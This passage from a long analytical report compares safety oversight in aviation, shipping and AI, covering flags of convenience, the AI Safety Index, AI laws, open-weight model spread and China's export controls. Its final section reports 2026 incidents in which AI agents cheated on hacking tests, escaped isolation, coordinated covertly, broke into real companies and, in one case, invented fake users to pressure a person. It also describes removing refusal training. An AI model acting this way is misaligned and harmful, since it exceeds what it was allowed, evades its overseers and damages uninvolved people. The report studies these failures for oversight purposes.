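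Such measures have changed regulators most clearly where airlines had a lot of foreign business to lose. After ICAO raised a significant safety concern about Thailand in 2015, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. Thailand set up a new regulator and made its international airlines requalify for their licences, and ICAO withdrew the concern in 2017. Airlines from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, few of which could have expected to fly to Europe anyway, were on the first EU list and were still on it almost twenty years later.

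Indonesia's history is harder to interpret. The EU banned all Indonesian airlines in 2007 and lifted the last of the bans in 2018. Indonesia's ICAO score rose from about 45 to about 80 per cent, but only between 2014 and 2017, so the ban was at best a slow remedy. Four months after the EU lifted the last bans, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea and killed 189 people. Indonesian investigators found faults in the airline's maintenance and in the design of the flight-control software. American regulators had approved that software, which shows that a country can improve its own oversight and still be exposed to another country's mistakes.

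Showing that ratings and bans prevent crashes is much harder. Suppose a country has 500,000 flights a year and three accidents per million flights, and a ban then leads it to halve that rate. Over five years, the expected number of accidents falls from 7.5 to 3.75. But a country whose rate had not changed would still have four or fewer accidents in five years about 13 per cent of the time. One country's record is therefore rarely enough to show whether a ban worked, and countries under a ban differ too much for a simple comparison. This uncertainty matters for proposals to certify countries for AI development, some of which are modelled on aviation.

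### Flags of convenience

A shipowner can choose a regulator much more easily than an airline can. Every ship that trades abroad must be registered with a country, called its flag state, which has the main duty to enforce safety rules on board. The International Maritime Organization, another UN agency, sets minimum standards, but flag states decide which of its treaties to join and how strictly to enforce them.

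Many countries run open registers, which accept ships with foreign owners. *15 Years of Shipping Accidents*, a review by Butt, Johnson and colleagues for the conservation group WWF, lists low taxes and fees, quick registration and flexible rules about crews as the attractions. By about 2011, open registers had over two-thirds of the world's shipping tonnage. The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) calls a ship's flag a "flag of convenience" when the people who really own and control the ship are in another country, and it campaigns against the practice.

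That definition is based on ownership and does not measure safety. The federation's list includes Panama and Liberia, but also Bermuda and Germany's second register, which Germany created to keep its ships from switching to cheaper flags. Butt and colleagues found that the list did not match the flags with the worst safety performance.

Alderton and Winchester (2002), in *Flag states and safety*, tested whether ships under flags of convenience have more accidents. They used a Lloyd's database of 3,194 serious and minor accidents to cargo vessels from 1997 to 1999, divided each flag's accidents by the number of ships in its fleet, and averaged the three years. Flags of convenience had higher accident rates than national flags and second registers. Rates varied widely among flags of convenience, and the newest and fastest-growing ones were the most likely to have poor records. Older ones such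 as Panama, Liberia and the Bahamas seemed to be tightening their rules, while newcomers such as Belize and Cambodia were attracting shipowners by demanding little of them.

This is some of the clearest evidence that newcomers with low standards have more accidents, but the study has weaknesses. It counts accidents per ship instead of per voyage, so a fleet that spends more time at sea will look worse. It also came out of a wider ITF-sponsored research project, although the study's distinction between old and new flags doesn't fit the federation's blanket criticism.

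A high accident rate under a flag doesn't prove that the flag caused the accidents. Suppose 100 sound ships each have a 2 per cent chance of an accident in a year, and 100 poorly maintained ones each have a 6 per cent chance. If all the poorly maintained ships move to one lax flag, its accident rate will be three times that of the other ships, but the expected total will still be eight accidents a year. The lax flag does harm if it lets owners keep sailing ships they would otherwise have to repair or scrap.

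Later studies found a smaller role for a ship's flag. Nævestad (2016) used four methods and concluded that the flag was only one of several risk factors, though ships under newer flags of convenience had a higher risk. One possible reason is that members of multinational crews misunderstand each other. Nævestad also found signs that ships under flags of convenience may do better than nationally flagged ships on some other safety factors.

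Sabine Knapp, an economist who has worked for the International Maritime Organization, said that flags were "not really important" for predicting future risk. She and a colleague studied records of 790,000 inspections, 50,000 incidents and more than 130,000 ships, according to TradeWinds, a shipping news service. The best predictors of a serious incident included the ship's size, its age and how long its real owner had been in business.

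However, a flag can contribute to accidents even if it does little to predict them. If a lax flag matters mainly because it accepts old ships from new and obscure owners, it will add little to a model that already includes the ship's age and its owner's experience. Removing the lax flag as an option could still reduce accidents. Knapp's result is a good reason for inspectors to consider a ship's age and ownership before its flag, but a weaker reason for governments to ignore lax registers.

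### What strict ports can do

Port inspections can partly make up for a flag state's neglect. Under port state control, inspectors board foreign ships and can detain them until their owners repair serious faults. An owner may register a ship in Cambodia to avoid strict rules, but if it calls at Rotterdam, Dutch inspectors can detain it, and each day of delay costs the owner money.

*The Econometrics of Maritime Safety*, a doctoral thesis by Knapp (2007), combined data on 183,000 port inspections and about 11,000 accidents. Knapp found a measurable effect of inspections on very serious accidents, which normally involve the loss of a ship, a death or severe pollution, but not on less serious ones. Inspectors may be better at finding a corroded hull or a failed pump than at preventing a minor error on the bridge. If so, this is encouraging, because inspections reduce the accidents that matter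 most, though even these are far smaller than a pandemic or a reactor disaster.

Inspections also differ from port to port. Knapp found that a ship's chance of detention depended heavily on where it was and how local inspectors treated faults. In 2023, authorities in the Asia-Pacific agreement detained more than 4 per cent of the ships they inspected, compared with 0.61 per cent under the Latin American agreement, according to TradeWinds. Some regional agreements put flags on white, grey and black lists according to faults and detentions, so the lists partly measure how strict the inspectors are.

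Past detention is a sign of higher risk. Nordic marine insurers found in 2018 that, among smaller ships, those detained in the previous three years were seven to nine times as likely to be lost. But more than 70 per cent of the ships in serious incidents in 2020 or 2021 had not been inspected in the same year. Knapp thinks better selection of ships to inspect could nearly halve the number of risky ships that inspectors miss.

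She also warns that ships which can't meet the standards of European and American ports end up in the Indian Ocean. Strict ports may therefore protect their own coasts partly by sending dangerous ships to other coasts. Total risk worldwide still falls if enough owners repair their ships instead of moving them.

### Tankers that avoid strict ports

The tankers that carry oil in breach of Western sanctions test this system hardest. Iran and Venezuela had used such ships for years, and their number grew quickly after Western countries restricted Russian oil exports in December 2022. Estimates of this "shadow fleet" range from several hundred ships to more than a thousand. Many are old, belong to recently created shell companies and have insurance that nobody can verify. A ship's age and its owner's inexperience are among the strongest predictors of accidents in Knapp's study.

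Their flags follow the pattern that Alderton and Winchester found. Under American pressure, Panama removed sanctioned ships and announced in 2025 that it would stop registering tankers more than 15 years old. Owners turned to smaller registers such as those of Gabon, the Comoros and Gambia. Some ships now claim a flag that the country never gave them, so no government supervises them. In November 2025 Gambia struck off dozens of tankers that had been using false certificates.

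Some of these tankers have had serious accidents. The *Pablo*, a 26-year-old tanker flying Gabon's flag, exploded off Malaysia in May 2023, and three of its crew went missing. It had already unloaded its oil, which prevented a much larger spill, but the wreck lay there for months while the Malaysian authorities looked for someone to pay for its removal. In July 2024 the *Ceres I* and a Singapore-flagged tanker, the *Hafnia Nile*, collided near Singapore and caught fire. These cases don't establish an accident rate, because the ships often switch off their tracking devices and change their names, so outsiders can't count their voyages reliably.

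Port inspectors have little power over a tanker that loads in Russia and unloads in India or China. The law of the sea gives it the right to pass through the Danish straits, and it can do so without entering a Danish port. Sanctions can also weaken the influence of strict countries, because an owner who has lost access to European ports has less reason to meet European standards.

Coastal states can also find it hard to punish the crew. On Christmas Day 2024, the *Eagle S*, a tanker registered in the Cook Islands, dragged its anchor across the Gulf of Finland and damaged a power cable and several data cables. Finnish prosecutors said the officers had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, while the officers blamed faulty equipment and bad weather. In October 2025, a Helsinki court dismissed the case, ruling that only the flag state or the officers' own countries could try them.

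Governments have more freedom to act against a ship flying a false flag, since a ship without a nationality loses much of its legal protection. In April 2025 Estonia stopped the tanker *Kiwala*, which was sailing without a valid flag. Inspectors found 40 faults, and Estonia released the ship about two weeks later, after its operators had dealt with them and registered it properly. By late September the ship had been renamed *Boracay*, and French forces boarded it off the Atlantic coast because it again could not prove its nationality. In January 2026 they boarded another tanker, the *Grinch*, in the Mediterranean on a similar suspicion.

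## How far do safety standards in AI differ, and do safeguards spread with the technology?

AI has no equivalent of ICAO's audits and accident counts. The closest thing to an audit score for AI developers is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.

### Grades for nine developers

The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff gathered company documents, benchmark results and news reports up to 3 June and sent every company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the evidence against fixed standards, each deciding how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the domain scores to get an overall score, where an A is worth 4 and an F is worth 0. The table shows the overall results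 and those for three of the six domains.

| Company | Country | Overall grade (score) | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B− | B |
| OpenAI | US | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | US | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C− |
| Meta | US | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C− | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | D− (0.88) | F | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D− (0.87) | F | D− | D− |
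| xAI | US | F (0.65) | D− | D | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F (0.47) | F | F | F |
| Mistral | France | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

The five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74, if we count Google DeepMind, which is based in London, as American like its owner. The difference between the highest and lowest American scores is about twice as large as that gap, and xAI scored below both Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The ranking fits Carlsmith's suggestion that care tends to increase with resources, since the top three companies also tend to have the most capable models. But companies with large policy departments can more easily produce the documents that the experts graded.

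The institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on what companies disclose and can't verify it. A developer that tests its models carefully in private can therefore get the same grade as one that doesn't test them. The institute also couldn't judge how well companies protect their models from theft, because they rarely disclose this. Some indicators have little to do with accidents. A company gains credit for answering the institute's survey, which xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not do, and for endorsing a 2025 statement against superintelligence that the institute organised.

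The gap is narrower for current harms, the domain that relies most on tests of the models themselves and includes four sets of safety benchmarks. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a C− in this domain, compared with a C for OpenAI and Google DeepMind and a D− for Meta.

Mistral objected that the framework doesn't suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases open-weight models, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download, run and modify. The objection is somewhat reasonable for indicators such as protecting safeguards against further training, which a company can hardly do once it has released the weights. But it doesn't explain the F for governance, because an open-weight developer can protect whistleblowers as well as any other developer.

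### Frameworks, tests and audits

In a safety framework, a developer publishes which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published one. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek have not, and the Future of Life Institute urges Mistral to publish a full one. Mistral and Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, each promised to publish one at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024.

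The published frameworks constrain companies to different degrees. The institute found no procedure at xAI that links crossing a danger threshold to a decision about release. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its safety advisers, and it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without its executives' agreement. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that four of the five companies with frameworks have also weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause, some of them through competitor clauses like those described earlier.

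Tests of models before release are more common than audits of whether companies followed their own rules. The institute praised OpenAI for using outside testers and Anthropic for committing to third-party audits, but asked Google DeepMind and Meta to arrange audits of their frameworks. All three Chinese companies got an F for risk assessment, although Alibaba Cloud disclosed more than the other two about its models' tendency to act against their users' intentions.

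The most detailed Chinese framework, the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, comes from outside these companies. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published it in July 2025. It covers accidents and loss of control as well as misuse. A model that crosses a "yellow line" needs extra safeguards, and one that crosses a "red line" should not be developed further or deployed. The laboratory tested Chinese and foreign models that month and found none beyond a red line, though most had crossed the yellow line for persuasion. Chinese researchers have developed standards much like the Western ones, but no Chinese company has to follow them.

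In December 2024, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu signed voluntary commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry association, which include testing models for dangers and keeping a dedicated safety team. But the institute attributes the Chinese companies' ratings largely to Chinese regulation rather than to their own initiative.

### What the law requires

The main laws use the amount of computing in a model's training, counted in arithmetic operations, to decide which developers have the heaviest duties.

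| Place | Developers covered | Main duties | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Any that offer a general-purpose model in the EU, with stricter duties above about 10^25 operations | Test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents | Duties since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| California | Those above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for companies with revenue over $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report critical incidents | January 2026 |
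| New York | Similar to California | Similar to California, but with 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days | January 2027 |
| China | Companies that offer generative AI to the public in China | Assess the model's security and register it before launch | August 2023 |
| United Kingdom | None | No law on the most advanced models | – |

Illinois also has a law, SB 315, which the institute's experts used as a reference alongside the Californian and New York laws. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, while California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. California also allows a company to weaken its safety framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

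These thresholds mean that the state laws apply to leaders much more than to followers. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the Chinese models with the most training had used roughly 2 × 10^25 operations by October 2026, and no released one was thought to have reached 10^26. That is above the European threshold but only a fifth of the Californian one. Z.ai develops one of the strongest open-weight models in the world, but its revenue would also exempt it from most of the Californian duties, because the law is meant to spare small companies. Its revenue in 2025 was $105 million, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

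Chinese law is stricter than American law in requiring a company to satisfy the regulator before it offers a chatbot to the Chinese public. The supporting standard focuses on banned political content, discrimination and privacy, and much less on models escaping control. The rules also exempt models that a company develops or uses but does not offer to the public in China. The EU act likewise exempts most research and testing before a model goes on the market. California asks the largest developers to assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of a model, which matters if an accident happens before release.

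Britain has no general law on AI safety and relies on agreements that let its AI Security Institute (UK AISI) test companies' models before release. The United States has no general federal law either, and the White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, but the government can still intervene under other laws. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used an export-control directive to suspend Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security. NDTV reports that the administration lifted its restrictions on Anthropic at the end of the month.

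It is too early to tell whether the European rules make developers more careful. Mistral, which is subject to the EU's act, came last in the index, but the institute stopped collecting evidence two months before the Commission could impose fines. The institute noticed that companies were publishing fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached.

### Four ways the technology spreads

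Other people can obtain the technology in several ways, regardless of what the law requires of the original developer. How much of the developer's safety work they get with it depends on how they obtain it.

| Route | What the recipient gets | What happens to the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | The trained model | Training to refuse dangerous requests is included but removable |
| Theft | The same, against the developer's wishes | The same |
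| Imitation | A new model trained on the answers of another | The imitator chooses which habits to copy |
| Independent work | A model of its own | None, except what it learns from published research |

Imitation, which engineers call distillation, needs only ordinary access to a model. A developer sends the model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing this to its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic competes with these companies, and outsiders can't easily check its figures.

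Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, may copy some abilities better than others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 does worse than the best American models at exploiting software flaws. One plausible reason is that a model can't learn from answers that the original provider blocks. If so, the provider's safeguards also slow the spread of the most dangerous skills, at least for a while.

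Someone who steals a model's weights can use the model without further training, because it is a set of files. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to its first LLaMA model, and within about a week somebody posted the weights online for anyone to download.

### Why safeguards don't bind someone with a copy

Refusal training changes a model's parameters so that the model tends to decline dangerous requests. Other protections run on the provider's servers. A separate program may check requests and answers, staff can suspend a customer, and engineers can withdraw a faulty version.

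Someone who downloads a model's weights gets its refusal training but can undo it by training the model further to comply. CAISI also mentions "abliteration", a method of editing a model so that it stops refusing. The provider's server-side checks don't come with the download, so the person running the copy would have to install equivalents, and they have little reason to restrict their own use.

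Removing a model's refusals mainly makes misuse easier. For accidents, it matters more that the developer of an open-weight model can't withdraw it or see what it is doing. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, then withdrew it days later and returned every user to the earlier version. A developer that finds a fault in open weights can publish a better model but can't make anyone switch. It will also hear of fewer accidents, because the people running copies have no duty to report them to it.

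Copies of open-weight models also have an advantage, because a hospital that has tested one can keep using exactly that version, while a provider's faulty update can reach all its customers on the same day. Open weights reduce this problem of shared design, described earlier, only if users choose different versions.

Safeguards are more likely to survive copying when they protect the person who runs the copy. A company that uses an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, doesn't want the agent to delete the company's files or fall under an outsider's control, so it has no reason to remove training that prevents this. In the earlier calculation, λ, the operator's share of the harm, is close to 1 for these accidents. Protections against harm to other people are less secure, because an operator may remove them to save money or finish a job sooner.

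### How long the lead lasts

The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute put two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, four to seven months behind the leading models on cyber tasks. The Decoder reports that the gap had been six to ten months in early 2025.

CAISI's estimates vary more. It placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier in May 2026, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and CAISI found it about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025, a lag of six months. On cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier.

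CAISI calculates these lags by putting models and tasks on one scale. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty b, its odds of solving the task are

P/(1 − P) = 10^((θ − b)/400)

where P is the probability of success. A model 400 points behind the leader has a tenth of the leader's odds, so it would solve about 9 per cent of the tasks that the leader solves half the time. The lag is the time since an American model first reached the follower's level.

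The choice of tasks affects the result. On a public set of software problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87. On a test that CAISI keeps private so that nobody can train on it, they scored 42 and 61. Z.ai had claimed that its model's coding ability was between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on CAISI's private test it scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6. Public benchmarks may therefore make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. The mathematics tests did little to distinguish the models, because nearly all of them scored above 95 per cent.

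Even the longer estimates leave little time to prepare. Suppose a leading developer starts a year-long study of how its new model fails. If downloadable models lag by four months, anyone could download an equally capable one eight months before the study ends, or four months before it ends if the lag is eight months.

One cautious company among those trailing the frontier would not lengthen the lag much, because several of them are close in capability. In November 2025 CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. In June 2026 Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model from any country, but Kimi K3 passed it on cyber tasks less than six weeks later. If Z.ai had kept GLM-5.2's weights private, an open-weight model with similar cyber abilities would have appeared only a few weeks later.

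### What the American evaluations found

These lags measure capability, but CAISI's evaluations also give some evidence of how well safeguards keep up. In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models were behind American ones in security as well as performance. When testers used a common trick for getting round refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

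GLM-5.2 did better the following summer. It refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when testers used such tricks. Publicly known attacks never hijacked it when it worked as an agent, and it held out longer than other open-weight models against attacks designed for it, though not as long as closed American ones. But it never refused in ten exercises that involved building a working attack on a web browser's software and had no openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions much more often than American models, though less often than other Chinese ones.

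UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 for *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder reports that the model's safeguards did not block the development of attacks or offensive cyber operations. Kimi K3 was the best open-weight model on these tasks, but its greater capability did not come with stronger refusals.

CAISI is a party to the rivalry it reports on. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs American export controls. In its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, CAISI warned of risks to US national security and listed the low adoption of DeepSeek's models as a shortcoming. Adoption matters to American companies, but low adoption isn't a safety problem.

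However, CAISI's results don't always favour American companies. Digital Watch reports that CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro more cost-efficient than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. The British institute's involvement in the Kimi K3 test is also some reassurance, although Britain is an American ally. Because the weights are public, Chinese or neutral researchers can repeat CAISI's published tests.

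The comparison's design is a bigger reason for caution than the evaluator's motives. CAISI tested the safeguards of the American models as the public gets them, with any filters the companies run on their servers, but it ran the Chinese models on its own machines, without any filters Z.ai or DeepSeek might use. This fairly compares what people can do with each model, since anyone can run a copy of the Chinese models without filters, but it is a poorer comparison of how careful the companies are. CAISI warns that tests of the Chinese companies' own services could give different results.

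CAISI also left the refusal training in place, so its figures understate how much help a determined user could get from a copy. OpenAI used a stricter test in 2025 before releasing its gpt-oss models as open weights. It trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and released the models after concluding that even this version did not reach its threshold for high risk. This test is more relevant to an open-weight model than counting refusals, because somebody is likely to remove the refusal training.

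### The case for openness

CAISI could test GLM-5.2's weights on its own machines without relying on Z.ai. To measure the closed American models' capabilities, it needed versions with the companies' filters switched off, which the public can't get. Open weights are especially useful for judging companies that disclose little, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, neither of which answered the Future of Life Institute's survey.

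Open weights also allow research that companies might not do. Scientists who study how a model represents a plan or a falsehood need access to its internal workings, which companies that sell use of their models usually withhold. With open weights, a university can do this research without a contract, and a safety method that works can spread as easily as the model.

Some of this research might make safeguards survive copying. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed texts on dangerous biology from a model's training data instead of teaching the model afterwards to refuse. This did little harm to the model's other abilities, and the model resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such texts. It could still use dangerous information included in a question, and the method can't remove a skill that also has many harmless uses, such as programming. For programming,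 a developer that wants to prevent harm may have to keep the weights private or release a weaker model.

*How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes other benefits of openness for Indian businesses, such as control over private data and running costs. But openness allows only partial scrutiny. ChinaTalk points out that Chinese developers usually publish the weights but keep the training data and code to themselves. Outsiders can find out how the finished model behaves, but not whether the company nearly lost control of an earlier version.

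Much of the benefit of openness doesn't depend on releasing the most capable model immediately. Researchers can learn a good deal from a year-old model, and by then the developer has had time to see how it fails. Some faults appear only in the most capable systems, but outsiders could study those under supervised access. This is a reason to release models openly after a delay, though a delay by one company achieves little while a competitor is only weeks behind.

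### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls that could affect its open-weight models. *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), a joint announcement by the commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and the science ministry, would add 40 technologies to a list of restricted exports, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban the export of six of the AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm JT&N.

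Under China's planned export curbs, a developer would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model, including its weights, if the model meets any one of three tests: 10^26 training operations, 2 trillion parameters, or a place among the world's top ten. ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models above 2 trillion parameters, including Kimi K3, and expects several more companies to pass that size with their next releases. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that Alibaba plans models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

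The draft is much less restrictive for open-weight models than this suggests. Technology that is already public would be exempt. Xie and Huang (2026) report in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, for the state news agency Xinhua, that developers who want to release new weights would get an automatic licence, which the commerce ministry describes as close to immediate approval. Foreign customers could keep using Chinese models through apps and online services without a licence. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, the columnist Catherine Thorbecke concludes that Beijing is showing that it could cut off the supply but is not doing so now.

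The ministry's main argument is about safety. Its spokesperson warned that non-state groups could use AI that writes malicious code, and of the combined risks of AI spreading and getting out of control. Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* likewise argues that the unregulated spread of advanced technology creates risks. Danzig makes a similar argument, but here the concern comes from the country he expected to be less careful.

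Many of the details fit commercial or strategic aims better. ChinaTalk classes the rules on large models mainly as intellectual property protection. A model can count as a world leader on "safety performance", among other measures, so a Chinese model might need a licence because it is among the ten safest. The list also includes some tools that help prevent harm. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) notes that it covers highly accurate systems for detecting AI-generated fakes, and AI that helps find software flaws, which both defenders and attackers use. The controls could therefore slow the spread of safeguards as well as dangerous abilities.

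Because public technology is exempt, developers also have a reason to release large models early, before the rules become final, perhaps with less testing than they would otherwise do. ChinaTalk points out this incentive and adds that a company could design its models to stay just below 2 trillion parameters.

The consultation closed on 15 November. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, still treats the list as a proposal. The only requirement in force is a temporary one that exporters register the listed technologies before transferring them abroad. Akin considers it unclear which activities this requirement covers. If Beijing later refuses licences for new weights, copies of Kimi K3 already downloaded abroad will keep working.

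## Have AI accidents come from the developers with the lowest standards?

The best-documented AI accidents of 2026 happened at OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with the highest grades in the Future of Life Institute's index. In most of these cases, someone gave an AI agent a practice hacking exercise, and the agent broke into someone else's computers. A person who did this on purpose could go to prison, but these were accidents because nobody intended the harm.

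| Developer | Date (2026) | Harm | Developer's explanation | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July | Break-in at Hugging Face, with theft of credentials and some private data | Agents cheating on a test and getting past weak isolation | METR and Redwood Research, for part of the incident |
| Anthropic, three cases | From April | Break-ins at three organisations | At first a testing error, later also faults in the models | METR has agreed to investigate |
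| Anthropic, fourth case | January | Break-ins at third parties | The same | METR has agreed to investigate |
| Google | May | Break-ins at three companies, without damage according to Google | A testing error | None announced |
| Anthropic's model in a British government test | July | Failed attack on a software project, and other unauthorised actions | A fault in the model | The government testers, who had set up the test |

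### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In early July OpenAI gave a very hard set of hacking exercises to several models that had fewer safeguards than its products have. The set had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents stuck on these 198 tasks looked for ways to cheat. They got out of their isolated environments, exchanged messages through an internal service and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the set but 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the attack.

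Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did. It went to the police without knowing who was responsible and announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company acknowledged its role two days later. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes the immediate consequences as limited but notes that the same behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. In June, OpenAI's agents had also reached the Australian Medicare portal without authorisation.

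Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several earlier warnings and failed to act on them. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message system and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, so security staff rebuilt the service and the tests resumed. The people leading that response didn't know about the messages, so, as with the Soviet reactor at Leningrad, one part of the organisation lacked information it needed from another.

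OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the incident: two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand complete records of agents' reasoning and actions. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

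That investigation is good evidence of what the agents did, but not of why OpenAI missed the warnings, because the earlier incidents and the company's own response were outside its scope. Wijk and colleagues also admit that they knew the report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting choices.

OpenAI afterwards locked away the model mainly responsible and delayed its most advanced training runs.

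### Break-ins during tests at Anthropic, Google and Meta

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what it found in 141,006 test runs. In three cases, a model had instructions to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open.

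Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional one, and got into a database with several hundred rows. It wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, but carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside computers ran within about an hour, and then entered the systems of a security company that owned one of those computers. The third model, which Anthropic used only for research, broke into one company and stopped after concluding that the target was real. Two of the three organisations had noticed nothing before Anthropic told them, and Anthropic could not immediately reach the third.

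Anthropic halted all its hacking tests on 23 July, the first day of the search. A week later it said the incidents were closer to operational failures than to faults in the models, which arguably had reason to think everything was simulated. In September, after a longer study, Anthropic withdrew that explanation. It now thinks the models were reckless and tended to interpret evidence in ways that let them continue. When researchers restarted the third case from various points, the model usually went on attacking, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. Anthropic had also missed a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

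Google's explanation is much like Anthropic's first one. Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* reports that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, again after a testing mistake left it connected to the internet. Google says the model did no damage and stopped each time it recognised a real company. That may be true, but Anthropic also found it encouraging when a model stopped, and changed its mind after running the case again.

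Meta has also disclosed a case. It said its AI had neither escaped a secure environment nor carried out an advanced attack, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

UK AISI tested Mythos 5 from 25 to 28 July with Anthropic's usual filters off and the internet connection open on purpose, so the British case did not depend on a faulty set-up. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In one run, it tried to add harmful code to a stranger's software project, and when he refused, it invented fake users to pressure him. He refused again, and the attack failed. Anthropic had stopped its own tests two days before this one began, but did not publish its findings until 30 July.

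### One contractor, several accidents

Irregular, a security firm in Tel Aviv, built the tests in all four of Anthropic's cases and ran the test in which Gemini broke into three companies. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms* reports that Irregular was also involved in incidents at OpenAI and Meta. The Hugging Face attack was a separate failure because it started on OpenAI's own infrastructure.

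This is the correlated failure described earlier for operators who share a design. Irregular told ETV Bharat that Google's problem was the same one that had affected other AI companies, so the cases aren't independent evidence about each company's standards. Which companies had the accident also depended partly on who hired Irregular, since a developer that didn't use its tests could not have had it.

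The shared contractor, Irregular, also helped to spread the warning by telling every affected developer in late July, after Anthropic had traced its incidents. Irregular also fixed the fault. Sharing a contractor doesn't excuse the developers, however, and Anthropic accepts that it could have checked beforehand whether the test machines were really offline, and that either it or Irregular could have watched the tests as they ran.

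METR also tests advanced models. In an initial search of its own evaluations, METR (2026) found no evidence that any agent had hacked a third party. This weakly supports the view that the set-up mattered more than the models, because METR's tests may have given agents less reason to attack anything.

### More capable systems and more tests

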